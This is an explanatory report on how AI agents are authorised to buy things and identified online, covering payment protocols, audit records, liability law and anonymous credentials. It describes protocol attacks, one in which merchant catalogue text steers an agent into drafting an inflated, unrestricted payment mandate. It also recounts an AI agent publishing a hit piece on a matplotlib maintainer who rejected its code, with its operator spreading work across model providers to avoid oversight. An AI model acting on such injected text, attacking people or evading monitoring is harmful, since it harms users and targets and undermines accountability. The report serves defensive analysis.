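The airline checks the two Checkout Mandates, and the wallet checks the two Payment Mandates. Each party confirms that the open mandate is genuine, that the agent named in it signed the closed mandate, and that the purchase is within the limits. If a $60 bag fee brings the total to $440, the wallet should refuse. The agent reveals only the limits that each party needs, so if Ana had approved three airlines, this one would see only its own name.

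Limits on a payment can cover the amount, payee, card, date and a budget for repeated purchases. AP2 defines only two kinds of limit on the basket, one for allowed merchants and one for acceptable items, identified by product code. Ana can list particular flights, but "no stop longer than two hours" would need a new kind of limit that the airline's software can evaluate. If the airline is unsure whether a basket meets her limits, it can ask her to come back and approve it.

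The $400 limit also doesn't by itself stop the agent from buying two tickets. AP2 forbids the agent to sign for a second basket unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, but AgentCo's own software has to enforce this rule. The wallet and the card network may reject a second attempt, but they don't have to. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter method, in which the system would reserve the money before issuing a single-use payment credential, so that two simultaneous requests couldn't both draw on the same $400. All five authors are executives at ChainIT, which sells such a system.

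AP2's current version doesn't cover one agent passing authority to another. If faresearch.example leaves out the bag fee and causes a mistake, its name may not appear in the mandates.

### Whose signature counts as Ana's?

AP2 allows two arrangements that give the airline a reason to believe Ana approved a mandate. In the first, an organisation the airline trusts, such as Ana's bank, issues a credential to her phone. She can use the credential to authorize any agent, and the airline doesn't need to know AgentCo.

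In the second, AgentCo provides the trusted surface and signs with its own key, so each airline has to decide whether to trust AgentCo. This is simpler to set up, but the signature is much weaker evidence if Ana's complaint is about AgentCo itself.

### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa vets agents and makes their public keys available to merchants, and the agents sign their web requests using the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. The airline can then tell that a Visa-approved agent is browsing or trying to pay. The agent can also send details that help the airline recognise Ana as a customer, but neither the signature nor these details prove that she approved a particular basket.

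Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2 and compatible with it. It creates a tamper-resistant record linking Ana's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase. The parties can consult this record in a dispute.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol relies on a restricted payment token. As Jiang, Yu and colleagues describe it in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the airline keeps the authoritative version of the basket. The token works only for a set amount and currency, at one merchant, in one checkout session, until it expires, so a thief would have little use for it. But the airline doesn't receive a mandate signed by Ana and must trust the agent's platform to have obtained her approval.

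| Protocol | What it proves | To whom | Who has to accept the agent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | That Ana, or a company signing for her, approved the basket or the limits | Merchant, wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network | Nobody, if the merchant trusts the issuer of Ana's credential; otherwise each merchant |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That an approved agent sent the request | Merchant | Visa |
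| Verifiable Intent | What Ana authorized and what the agent bought | Merchant, card issuer and card network | Mastercard, for its Agent Pay service |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | That a payment provider allowed a limited payment | Merchant and payment processor | The merchant and the payment provider |

An airline could combine them, for example by using Visa's protocol to recognise the agent and AP2 to check Ana's limits.

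### The FIDO Alliance's attempt at a common standard

The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with digital signatures. On April 28, 2026, it announced two lines of work on agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A new group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is studying how agents should authenticate themselves and receive authority from users. An existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents.

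Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the payments group. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group will evaluate and develop both, so the final standard may differ from either.

This work was still unfinished in September. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, listed the main tasks still ahead, including giving users a phishing-resistant way to authorize agents and letting merchants and banks verify that authority. He reported that companies were already using agents for real purchases but hesitated when the stakes were high.

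*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 by August, and Google's published code covered only part of the protocol.

### Using a valid approval twice, or in the wrong place

Payment approvals can also be replayed, even by accident, as when an agent retries after a lost connection. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) studied such failures in AP2 and tested two repairs: tying each approval to the details of its transaction, and accepting it only once. Both were necessary, because with only the first, an approval could still be used to pay twice for the same purchase, and with only the second, it could be used for the wrong purchase. The size of the extra records depends on how many payments are in progress at once, so they needn't grow forever. Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay.

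Jiang and colleagues then used an automated proof tool to look for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a bad result. They examined AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and two other payment protocols, and found 40 previously undocumented problems, including ten in AP2 and five in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Three examples:

- **The wrong merchant.** AP2's sample code compares merchants by an identifier, but falls back on the name and website if an identifier is missing. A different seller with the same displayed details could pass. The researchers would make a verified identifier compulsory. AP2's rules already require an identifier, but an example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification leaves it out.
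- **A skipped check.** A developer can call AP2's verification software without supplying the hash of the final basket, and the software then doesn't compare it. The repair is to require the hash every time.
- **A second charge.** One version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's interface requires a label that lets the merchant recognise a repeated request, but another version makes the label optional. A retry could then pay twice. The repair is to require the label in both.

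The researchers wrote a fix for each problem and used the same tool to confirm that the fixed model no longer had the problem. They caution that the 40 findings concern specifications and sample code, and have not been demonstrated in live payment systems.

### A genuine approval for the wrong purchase

These repairs don't help if the agent asks Ana to sign the wrong thing. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and demonstrated attacks on their own test system. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant says in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be known only at checkout. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees the higher limit, accepts the explanation and approves. The merchant can then charge $80 for the same camera with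 every signature valid.

The proposed repairs are mostly ordinary software rules. Text from a merchant could state a price but never raise the user's limit. The trusted surface would show the exact maximum, warn if the mandate allowed payment to anyone, and refuse to sign for more than the user's original limit. To enforce the limit, it needs a reliable copy, which Ana could provide by typing $400 into a form herself, so that no model has to interpret her words.

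In another attack, a thief with a stolen card runs an agent that attaches a low fraud-risk score to the payment and claims that the cardholder has already passed an extra check. AP2's reference software does not verify where this information came from. Aviv and colleagues would accept it only if an authorized source had signed it.

AP2's designers expect some agents to choose badly and rely on the limits to cap the damage, but Ana could still end up with a $400 ticket she can't use.

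### Who pays for a ticket that was allowed but unwanted?

Suppose Ana approved a list of twelve flights, and the agent picked the one with a nine-hour layover. The airline provided the flight it sold at the price it signed. Cardholders usually dispute a charge because they didn't authorize it, or because the goods never arrived or were not as described. None of these reasons fits Ana's case well. AP2 may weaken her case further, because the airline can produce her signed approval.

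US law is unlikely to help Ana much. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Ana did give AgentCo authority. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has a similar exception for anyone the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank that person is no longer authorized. These rules predate AI agents, and it isn't clear how they apply to software that misinterprets its instructions.

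If the agent spends $440, AP2 gives Ana a better argument, because the wallet had her signed $400 limit and was supposed to check it. Without AP2, the airline could say that the agent appeared to have permission. But AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss. It is meant to provide evidence that payment networks can use to develop liability rules, and it leaves dispute handling to others.

European payment rules require the customer's approval for many online payments to be tied to a specific amount and payee. Ana's approval of a finished basket fits this requirement well, but a limit she set the night before may not, because the final price wasn't known when she set it.

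Ana could also try to recover the money from AgentCo by arguing that it misread her request. The mandates show what she approved, but they don't include the conversation in which she asked for a cheap flight without a long stop. Aviv and colleagues point out that the mandate for a marketplace purchase may name only the marketplace, even if another company set the price and supplied the goods. For the nine-hour stop, Ana's best hope is probably the airline's cancellation policy or a promise in AgentCo's terms to cover its agent's mistakes.

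## Can records and identifiers show who is responsible when an agent does harm?

When an agent does harm, somebody has to establish which agent did it and who runs it (attribution), what people told it and what it did (evidence), and who must pay (liability). A digital signature supplies only part of the attribution. It lets the airline trace a bad booking to the domain agentco.example, but not to the running copy of the agent that made the booking or to the company that owns the domain.

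### An agent whose operator nobody could find

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a free program for operating agents. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy.

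Everybody knew which account was responsible, but the account didn't identify a person. The agent stayed active on GitHub while nobody claimed it. Its operator then contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the operator's explanation, which Shambaugh relayed in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, the agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator apologised, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

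The operator gave no name, so Shambaugh has little way to check any of this. GitHub's terms of service make a human responsible for each automated account, but they require only a valid email address from that person and provide no way to find whoever is liable.

### Identifiers for individual agents

Chan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *IDs for AI Systems*. They compare it to aviation, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. An AI system's identifier would likewise belong to one instance, such as a single chat session, and people dealing with that instance could look up information about it. For the copy working for Ana, the entry might look like this:

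```
Instance:        7f3a-0192
System:          AgentCo Travel, version 4.1
Operator:        agentco.example
Certifications:  (safety tests this version has passed)
To stop it:      stop@agentco.example
```

The company that deploys the system could create these identifiers and answer queries about them. The airline would see the entry above, while AgentCo would keep a private record linking instance 7f3a-0192 to Ana, which an investigator with legal authority could request. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile where an agent can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

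This would work fairly well for AgentCo, which has a business to protect and staff to answer the email. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had no company behind it, only one person running free software on a machine they controlled, who could have left out the identifier or made one up. The model providers presumably had customer accounts for that person, but a blog post doesn't show which provider's model wrote it. An identifier would have helped only if GitHub had required automated accounts to have one before publishing and had checked that someone reliable vouched for it.

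### Proving which company is behind a domain

Ana can't sue agentco.example, which is only a name, so she needs to identify the company that owns it. Many businesses already have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that leads to a public entry with the company's registered name, address and, in many cases, parent company. Financial regulators promoted the system after the 2008 crisis, when banks had trouble working out which companies owed them money.

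The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees LEIs, has also created a signed version that software can check. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, lists GLEIF among the organisations now working on trust for AI agents. In Ana's case, the chain of signatures could be:

GLEIF → approved issuer → AgentCo Ltd → the key its agents use

The issuer checks the company before signing, and the company then signs for the people or, in this example, the software acting in its name. The airline could trace a booking through these signatures to a registered company with an address for legal papers. Unlike extended validation, the scheme wouldn't rely on people to notice a company name.

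A swindler can still register a shell company, and private individuals generally can't get an LEI unless they run a business. The attacker in the Matplotlib case would have had no credential. If GitHub had required one from every automated account, it would also have shut out hobbyists who run harmless agents.

### What each party would record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on evidence. In its example, a user asks their agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To request a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong.

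In their design, the user's software, the agents and the services they call each record their own part of the job. There are four types of record:

- **Interaction records** hold conversations, including the user's instructions and approvals.
- **Action records** hold what happened when an agent used a tool or called a service.
- **Delegation records** hold the authority that one party gave another, with its limits.
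- **Authorization transition records** hold changes in permission, such as an approval or a cancellation.

Every record for the same job carries the same trace ID, and a parent ID that points to the event that led to it. The agents pass these IDs along with their requests, either in an HTTP header or inside an OAuth token. Take the purchase in which faresearch.example left out a $60 bag fee and Ana paid $440. Simplified, the main records would be:

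| Record | Made by | Parent | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | Ana's app | None | "One ticket to Lisbon, at most $400" |
| del-1 | agentco.example | int-1 | faresearch.example may read fares for ten minutes |
| act-1 | airline.example | del-1 | Sent faresearch.example a $380 fare and a $60 bag fee |
| act-2 | faresearch.example | act-1 | Sent agentco.example a $380 fare |
| act-3 | airline.example | int-1 | Sold agentco.example a ticket for $440 |

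An auditor can compare act-1 with act-2 to see that the fee disappeared at faresearch.example, and int-1 with act-3 to see that AgentCo then bought a ticket above Ana's limit. The airline's records matter most here, because services have to record the request they received rather than the agent's description of it.

Faresearch.example might later rewrite act-2 to include the fee. To expose such changes, each party can register its important records with a public log of the same general kind as Certificate Transparency's. The log returns a signed receipt:

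*receipt* = Sign(log's private key, Hash(act-2) + position in the log)

If faresearch.example edits the record, the record's hash no longer matches the receipt. But the receipt shows only that the record existed when it was registered, so faresearch.example could have registered a false one. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore let a record carry attestation, which is signed evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when the agent acted. Attestation makes it harder to substitute a program that writes false records. It doesn't show that the genuine program recorded the facts correctly, so the auditor still needs the airline's version.

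An operator that keeps the only records of its own agent can alter or withhold them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to keep the records, though they allow the operator to keep them if they go into a log. Agents could also send each other copies of their records. The design can't protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or against operators who all collude.

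The records also create a privacy problem. Flanagan imagines someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals much more than a list of the airline sites the agent visited. Logs can store only a hash of the conversation and leave the text elsewhere, but even a hash shows that something happened at a certain time. A shared trace ID also lets services connect one person's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the ID so that only auditors can read it, or giving each service a different one where nobody needs to connect them.

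In the Shambaugh case, such records could have settled whether the operator ordered the attack or read it first, because the interaction records would include the operator's instructions. A shared trace ID could also have linked the work the operator split among several model providers. But the operator controlled the machine and had no obligation to record anything. Even complete records might have identified the operator only as "user-123", the kind of label Kühlewind and Birkholz use in their examples.

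### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

In May 2026 Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a session to prepare a working group called AUDIT. Kühlewind (2026) writes in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that most of the parts the group needs already exist. For example, OAuth handles delegation, and other IETF standards cover attestation and logs. The group would adapt these and write one entirely new part, a common format for the records.

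Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the announcement on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains where some steps use cookies, API keys or other non-OAuth credentials. These steps are a serious gap for a design that carries its IDs partly in OAuth tokens. An agent working in Ana's browser uses her cookies, so the airline may receive neither a token nor a trace ID.

The IETF declined the request on July 6, and Kühlewind's public request history lists no reason. The IETF was willing to discuss agents, since its *BOF Requests* page shows that it had approved sessions on finding agents and on how they communicate.

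AUDIT did get a "Birds of a Feather" session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a problem is clear enough, and enough people want to work on it, to justify a working group. The agenda included half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter and ten minutes for closing questions, but no presentations of particular solutions. It is still unclear whether a working group will follow. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture remains an individual draft with no formal standing, so operators that want to keep compatible records today have no agreed format.

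### What the law does when an agent exceeds its permission

Lawyers also talk about agents and principals, but their agents are people or companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. AgentCo, unlike its program, can owe Ana legal duties, and it may be her agent in the legal sense if it agreed to act for her and under her control. AgentCo may try to avoid this by saying in its terms of service that it only supplies software.

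If AgentCo is her legal agent, the old rules fit the $440 ticket quite well:

- **Actual authority** covers what AgentCo could reasonably believe Ana wanted. A $440 purchase falls outside it, because she said $400.
- **Apparent authority** can still bind Ana if her own conduct gave the airline good reason to think she had approved the purchase.
- **Ratification** means accepting an unauthorized act afterwards. If Ana learns about the extra $40 and takes the flight without objecting, she has probably ratified the purchase.
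- **Subagents** are the responsibility of the agent that appointed them. If faresearch.example is one, AgentCo answers to Ana for its mistake and can then try to recover the money from it.

Ana may therefore be able to claim the $40 from AgentCo even if the airline is entitled to keep it. She would need evidence of her instruction, which the records described above would supply.

If AgentCo only supplied a tool, Ana would have to rely on her contract with the company, consumer law or proof of negligence. She can't escape a purchase just because no person reviewed it, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract without that review.

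Companies have also failed to shift blame to their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and fault.

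Someone outside the transaction has a harder time holding anyone responsible. An employer is generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but software isn't an employee. Shambaugh would probably have to show that the post contained false statements of fact and that the operator was at least negligent. An operator who hadn't read the post would have some defence at first, but a weaker one if they learned about it and left the agent running.

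He would also need a defendant. In the US a person can sue an unnamed party and ask a court to make GitHub or a model provider hand over account records. This costs money, courts often want to see a plausible case first, and the records may identify the account holder only by a disposable email address.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, but only for injury, property damage and lost data. It wouldn't cover Ana's $40 or the damage to Shambaugh's reputation, and it exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

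### What governments have issued

Official work on agent identity has so far produced questions and advice. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents and published its concept paper on agent identity and authorization, which asked industry how existing methods should apply. On August 27, it published Fisher and Galluzzo's article on why agents need a strong identity foundation. None of this requires operators to register their agents or establishes who is liable for an agent's mistakes.

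Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It too is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding and requires certain systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but that wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, who already knew.

### Will harmful operators register?

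People who intend harm have good reason to avoid identifiers and records. They can run open-source agents on rented machines, use stolen accounts or register an empty company. Avoiding identification can take little effort. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh used separate accounts and several model providers, and remained anonymous even after coming forward. A voluntary register would mostly list the operators who were already easiest to find.

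But a website can limit what these operators do without catching them. It can let an unattributed agent read public pages, restrict how often the agent posts, and ask for an accountable contact before the agent publishes or buys anything. Gmail did something similar when it required senders to authenticate their mail.

GitHub was well placed to try this. It hosted both the agent's blog and the rejected code, so it could have let the account submit code but not publish a website until a known person or company took responsibility. This might have worked on an operator who was careless rather than malicious, as this one claimed to be, but someone determined to defame Shambaugh could have moved the blog to another host.

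The limits also work only if the website can recognise an agent, and many agents look like ordinary visitors. If GitHub can't tell them apart, it has to apply the same limits to every new account without a known owner. That would burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a programmer who doesn't want an employer to see a side project.

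## Can a website limit agents without learning who sent them?

A website that demands a known owner for every account turns away people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and it may not need the name. Nottingham lists six reasons why sites want to authenticate bots. For each, he considers whether the site has to recognise a specific bot and whether it has to know the person or organisation behind it:

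| What the site wants to do | Recognise a specific bot? | Know who is behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop excessive traffic | No | No |
| Control which bots get in | Yes for a list of allowed or banned bots; not necessarily for a condition such as payment | The same |
| Show bots different content | Usually | Usually |
| Audit how bots behave | Not necessarily | Not necessarily, but acting on the results may require it |
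| Separate bots from people in visitor statistics | No, unless it wants to compare bots | No, with the same exception |
| Admit its own suppliers, such as a security scanner | Yes | It normally knows them already |

Blocking particular bots and showing them different content are two of the purposes for which a name helps most, and they are also the most disputed. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, gives examples of blocking that would go against the public interest: a housing site could shut out bots that look for discrimination, and a shop could shut out bots that compare prices.

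### What linked requests reveal

Names and lasting identifiers also expose the people agents serve. Suppose Ana is Flanagan's traveller with the medical condition and the secret job interview, and her agent shows the same identifier everywhere. The airline sees a question about carrying oxygen on board, a pharmacy sees a price check, and a hotel sees a search for rooms near a rival company's office.

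Each site learns little by itself, but a data broker that bought all three records could work out that Ana is ill and looking for a new job. If the requests also carried her instructions, the broker would learn that she will pay up to $400 and lets her agent buy without asking her. An airline that knew this would have less reason to offer her a $380 fare.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) rejects extending Web Bot Auth from operators to their individual users as an unacceptable privacy risk. A restaurant that wants to stop one abusive AgentCo customer without blocking the others therefore needs a different tool.

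### A token that its issuer can't recognise

With an anonymous credential, a site can limit a visitor to 100 requests without using an identifier to link the 101st request to the others, because the visitor holds the allowance.

The simplest version uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, works this way. One form of it relies on a pair of exponents, *e* (public) and *d* (private), chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then *d* gives the original number back. Leaving out some padding, and keeping only remainders after division by a large public number, the steps are:

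```
1. Ana's software picks two random numbers, k and r.
   It sends the issuer:       b = Hash(k) × r^e

2. The issuer signs b:        b^d = Hash(k)^d × r

3. Ana's software divides by r:   s = Hash(k)^d
```

The pair (*k*, *s*) is the token. To spend it, Ana's agent shows both numbers to the website, which checks that *s*^*e* equals Hash(*k*) and that nobody has spent *k* before. The issuer saw only *b*. For any token, some value of *r* would have produced that *b*, so the issuer's records fit every token equally well. Even if the issuer and the website share their records, they can't use the numbers to connect the purchase of a token with its use.

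The rate limit comes from rationing the tokens. AgentCo could vouch for each logged-in customer and let the issuer sign at most 100 tokens per customer per hour. AgentCo has a reason to be strict because the issuer could stop trusting it. The scheme hides Ana from the issuer and the websites, but not from AgentCo if her agent runs on its servers.

Privacy Pass already handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. But it is a clumsy way to limit agents. Cloudflare calculates that 1,000 tokens require about 500 kilobytes of extra communication. A site that detects abuse can't cancel a visitor's remaining tokens.

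Anonymous Credit Tokens, a newer design under discussion at the IETF, replace the pile of tokens with one credential that contains a hidden balance. Suppose the airline gives Ana's agent 20 credits:

1. The agent asks for a page that costs one credit. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that its balance is at least one.
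2. The airline marks the old credential as spent and issues a new one with a balance of 19. It can subtract the credit without seeing the total.
3. If the agent misbehaves, the airline declines to issue a new credential, and the agent has nothing left to spend.

If the balance were visible, the airline could give Ana an unusual one, such as 7,313, and recognise her when she came back. The agent also must finish one request before making the next. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) presents this rule as a defence against sharing, since fifty people can't use one credential at once. The rule would also slow an honest agent trying to open several pages together. A related design allows simultaneous requests up to a fixed limit.

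In their basic form, both newer designs require the issuer and the website to hold the same secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions whose credentials anyone can check are possible but take more computing power.

### Rescorla and Barnes's proposal

Rescorla and Barnes want to hide the operator as well. In their design, an organisation called an anchor vets operators, and a moderator, which may be the website itself, enforces the limits. Suppose faresearch.example wants to compare fares without letting airline.example single it out:

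1. **Registration.** Faresearch.example satisfies the anchor's policy, for example by proving that it is a registered company or paying $100. The anchor signs an endorsement.
2. **First visit.** Faresearch.example gives the airline a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement, along with a number called a nullifier.
3. **Credential.** If the airline accepts the anchor and hasn't seen the nullifier before, it issues a credential with a usage limit.
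4. **Later visits.** Faresearch.example spends the credential in the way described above.

A simplified nullifier would be:

*nullifier* = Hash(secret in the endorsement, "airline.example", this week)

An endorsement always gives the same nullifier at the same site in the same week, so faresearch.example can't collect a second credential when the first runs out. The endorsement gives a different nullifier at another airline, so the two airlines can't match their records.

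The airline learns which anchor vetted the operator and that it has not already seen this endorsement this week. It can set a higher limit for an anchor that vets heavy users, but every customer of that anchor gets the same limit. If several anchors follow equivalent policies, the proof can hide which one vetted the operator.

After abuse, the airline can cut off the credential but can't ban faresearch.example by name. The next week, the operator can redeem its endorsement again, and the airline won't recognise the operator. A longer window would extend the penalty, but an honest operator that lost its credential would also wait longer for a new one. The airline can complain to the anchor, but the credential doesn't show which customer to investigate. If the anchor does nothing, the airline can only reject all of the anchor's customers.

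Rescorla and Barnes accept that their design can't be used to keep lists of individual bots, audit a bot's behaviour or authenticate a site's suppliers. They left these abilities out because they would also let sites discriminate against particular bots. The July draft is an early proposal that has not had significant security analysis. It also notes that the protocol it builds on seems to have a flaw. The protocol's nullifier appears to omit the site's name, which might prevent an operator from using one endorsement at several sites.

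### When the agent carries its user's credential

That underlying protocol comes from engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) also lets an agent use a credential that belongs to its user. A service that already knows Ana, such as one where she has a paid subscription, would act as the anchor. Her agent could then visit a new site using her good standing with that service, and the credential wouldn't show whether Ana or the agent was browsing.

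If a malicious page hijacked Ana's agent and made it flood the airline with requests, Ana could lose her own access too. Agents can avoid this by using anchors and credentials separate from their users', but the site can then treat them differently from people.

This work grew out of Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla (2026) explains that a site trying to stop mass abuse needs only a rate limit tied to a scarce anchor, such as a phone number or a subscription, so that an attacker can't keep starting over. The site would not learn which anchor Ana used, since even that could reveal where she has accounts. Because the site can't tell the anchors apart, it has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, set low enough for the weakest anchor it accepts. PACT was not yet live at the end of July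 (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*).

One person may have several endorsements. If an abuser can make *X* requests before a site cuts off a credential, and holds *E* endorsements that the site accepts, the total is:

*X* × *E*

If a site allows 50 requests per endorsement, someone with eight endorsements can make 400. Sites therefore have to choose anchors that cover most honest visitors without letting anyone make too many requests.

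### Proving that one person stands behind an agent

A personhood credential would bring *E* down to one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose that an issuer check that each applicant is a real person and give each person at most one credential. The holder would have a different pseudonym at every website, and neither the issuer nor the websites could connect them, even by working together. One way to produce the pseudonym is to leave the date out of the nullifier:

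*pseudonym* = Hash(Ana's secret, "airline.example")

Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use these credentials to vouch for AI agents. Ana could start a thousand agents, but at the airline they would all share her pseudonym and one allowance. The airline could also ban that pseudonym permanently without learning her name. Rescorla and Barnes's design doesn't allow permanent bans.

An agent can prove that someone who enrolled once has approved it, but not that this person is still in charge or that the agent is following instructions. For example, Ana might have rented her credential to a ticket reseller. Permanent bans would discourage this, because she couldn't get another credential, but they would also make mistakes much more serious. The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a site that accepts two issuers may give some people two allowances.

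PACT offers less than this, although its announcement also used the word "personhood". CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) reports that it is unclear what counts as sufficient knowledge of personhood, and that the term seems to include software authorised by a real user. An endorsement based on a subscription shows that somebody paid, and one person can pay for several subscriptions.

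### Resale, tracing and the choice of issuers

A critic on the blog rud.is (2026) argues that any transferable credential will attract sellers. "Token farms" would collect credentials in bulk, and issuers would respond by tying them to approved hardware, which would give device makers control over who can use the web. Mozilla opposes hardware checks for that reason. Its best answer to token farms is that attackers pay as much for a subscription as anyone else, and that sites can quickly cut off abused credentials.

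How well a request limit deters abuse depends on what each request is worth to the abuser. Suppose a fraudulent endorsement costs $5 and allows 50 requests before the site stops the abuser. Copying a million pages would take 20,000 endorsements and cost $100,000, which would deter most scrapers. But a reseller who used 50 requests to buy 50 concert tickets, at a profit of $100 each, would make $5,000 with a single $5 endorsement.

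Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity also makes it harder for sites to notice somebody trying stolen passwords on many accounts, because the credentials don't connect the attempts. Two clients could also share an endorsement and use it at different sites. Websites can still look at IP addresses, but agent authentication was supposed to improve on those weak signals.

Somebody also has to decide which anchors to trust. Rescorla and Barnes want operators to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors or many that follow the same few policies. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) says that a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but that its designers must "pick two". Cloudflare hopes an open market of issuers can eventually provide all three, but admits it doesn't yet fully know how to build one.

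The critic on rud.is expects credentials to become compulsory without anyone deciding that they should. As more visitors carry them, site operators will grow a little more suspicious of those who don't, including archive crawlers and people who use unusual browsers. Cloudflare concedes that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." It replies that sites already demand accounts and collect browser fingerprints, whereas a visitor can at least see what a credential is meant to prove. That is a good reason to replace a login page with a credential, but not to ask for one on pages that are open to everyone today.

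### Which actions need a name?

A rate limit works against harm that grows with the number of requests, but it does much less when a single request can cause serious harm. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only one blog post, which any reasonable limit would have allowed.

| Action | Is an anonymous credential enough? |
|---|---|
| Reading public pages or comparing fares | Yes, because the main risk is volume |
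| Claiming one free trial per person | Yes, if it is a personhood credential |
| Reserving a restaurant table | Usually, with a low limit or a deposit |
| Publishing under an automated account | Not if someone must answer for a harmful post |
| Buying a flight or opening medical records | No, because the service needs to know whose ticket or records they are |
| Scanning a site for security flaws | No, because the site has to know that it hired the scanner |

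Ana's agent can therefore compare fares anonymously for a week and give her name only when it buys the ticket. The airline would learn about the purchase but not about the flights she considered and rejected. The agent has to keep the search separate from the purchase, because if it uses the same cookies or home IP address for both, the airline can connect them however good the cryptography is. Timing can also reveal who Ana is. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that if a visitor presents a credential moments after the site issued one, the site can guess that the two are the same. The site can make the guess easier by controlling how long issuing takes, so they suggest that the agent set a time limit after which it won't present a credential it has just obtained.

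## Which designs give a few companies control over which agents get in?

Even with an anonymous credential, Ana's agent can use airline.example only if the airline accepts the organisation that vouched for her. Every design for identifying agents requires someone to make a choice like this. If most websites leave the choice to the same company, that company becomes a gatekeeper whose approval others need in practice to reach users or websites. A company can become a gatekeeper without a standard that gives it the role, as Google did for email senders and Apple did for certificate authorities.

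### Six tests

Six questions help to find out who holds the power in a design:

1. Who can issue an identifier to an agent?
2. Who decides whether websites accept it?
3. What does entry cost, in money or paperwork?
4. How do websites treat agents that don't sign their requests?
5. Does a good record at one website help at others?
6. Who can revoke an identifier, and who hears an appeal?

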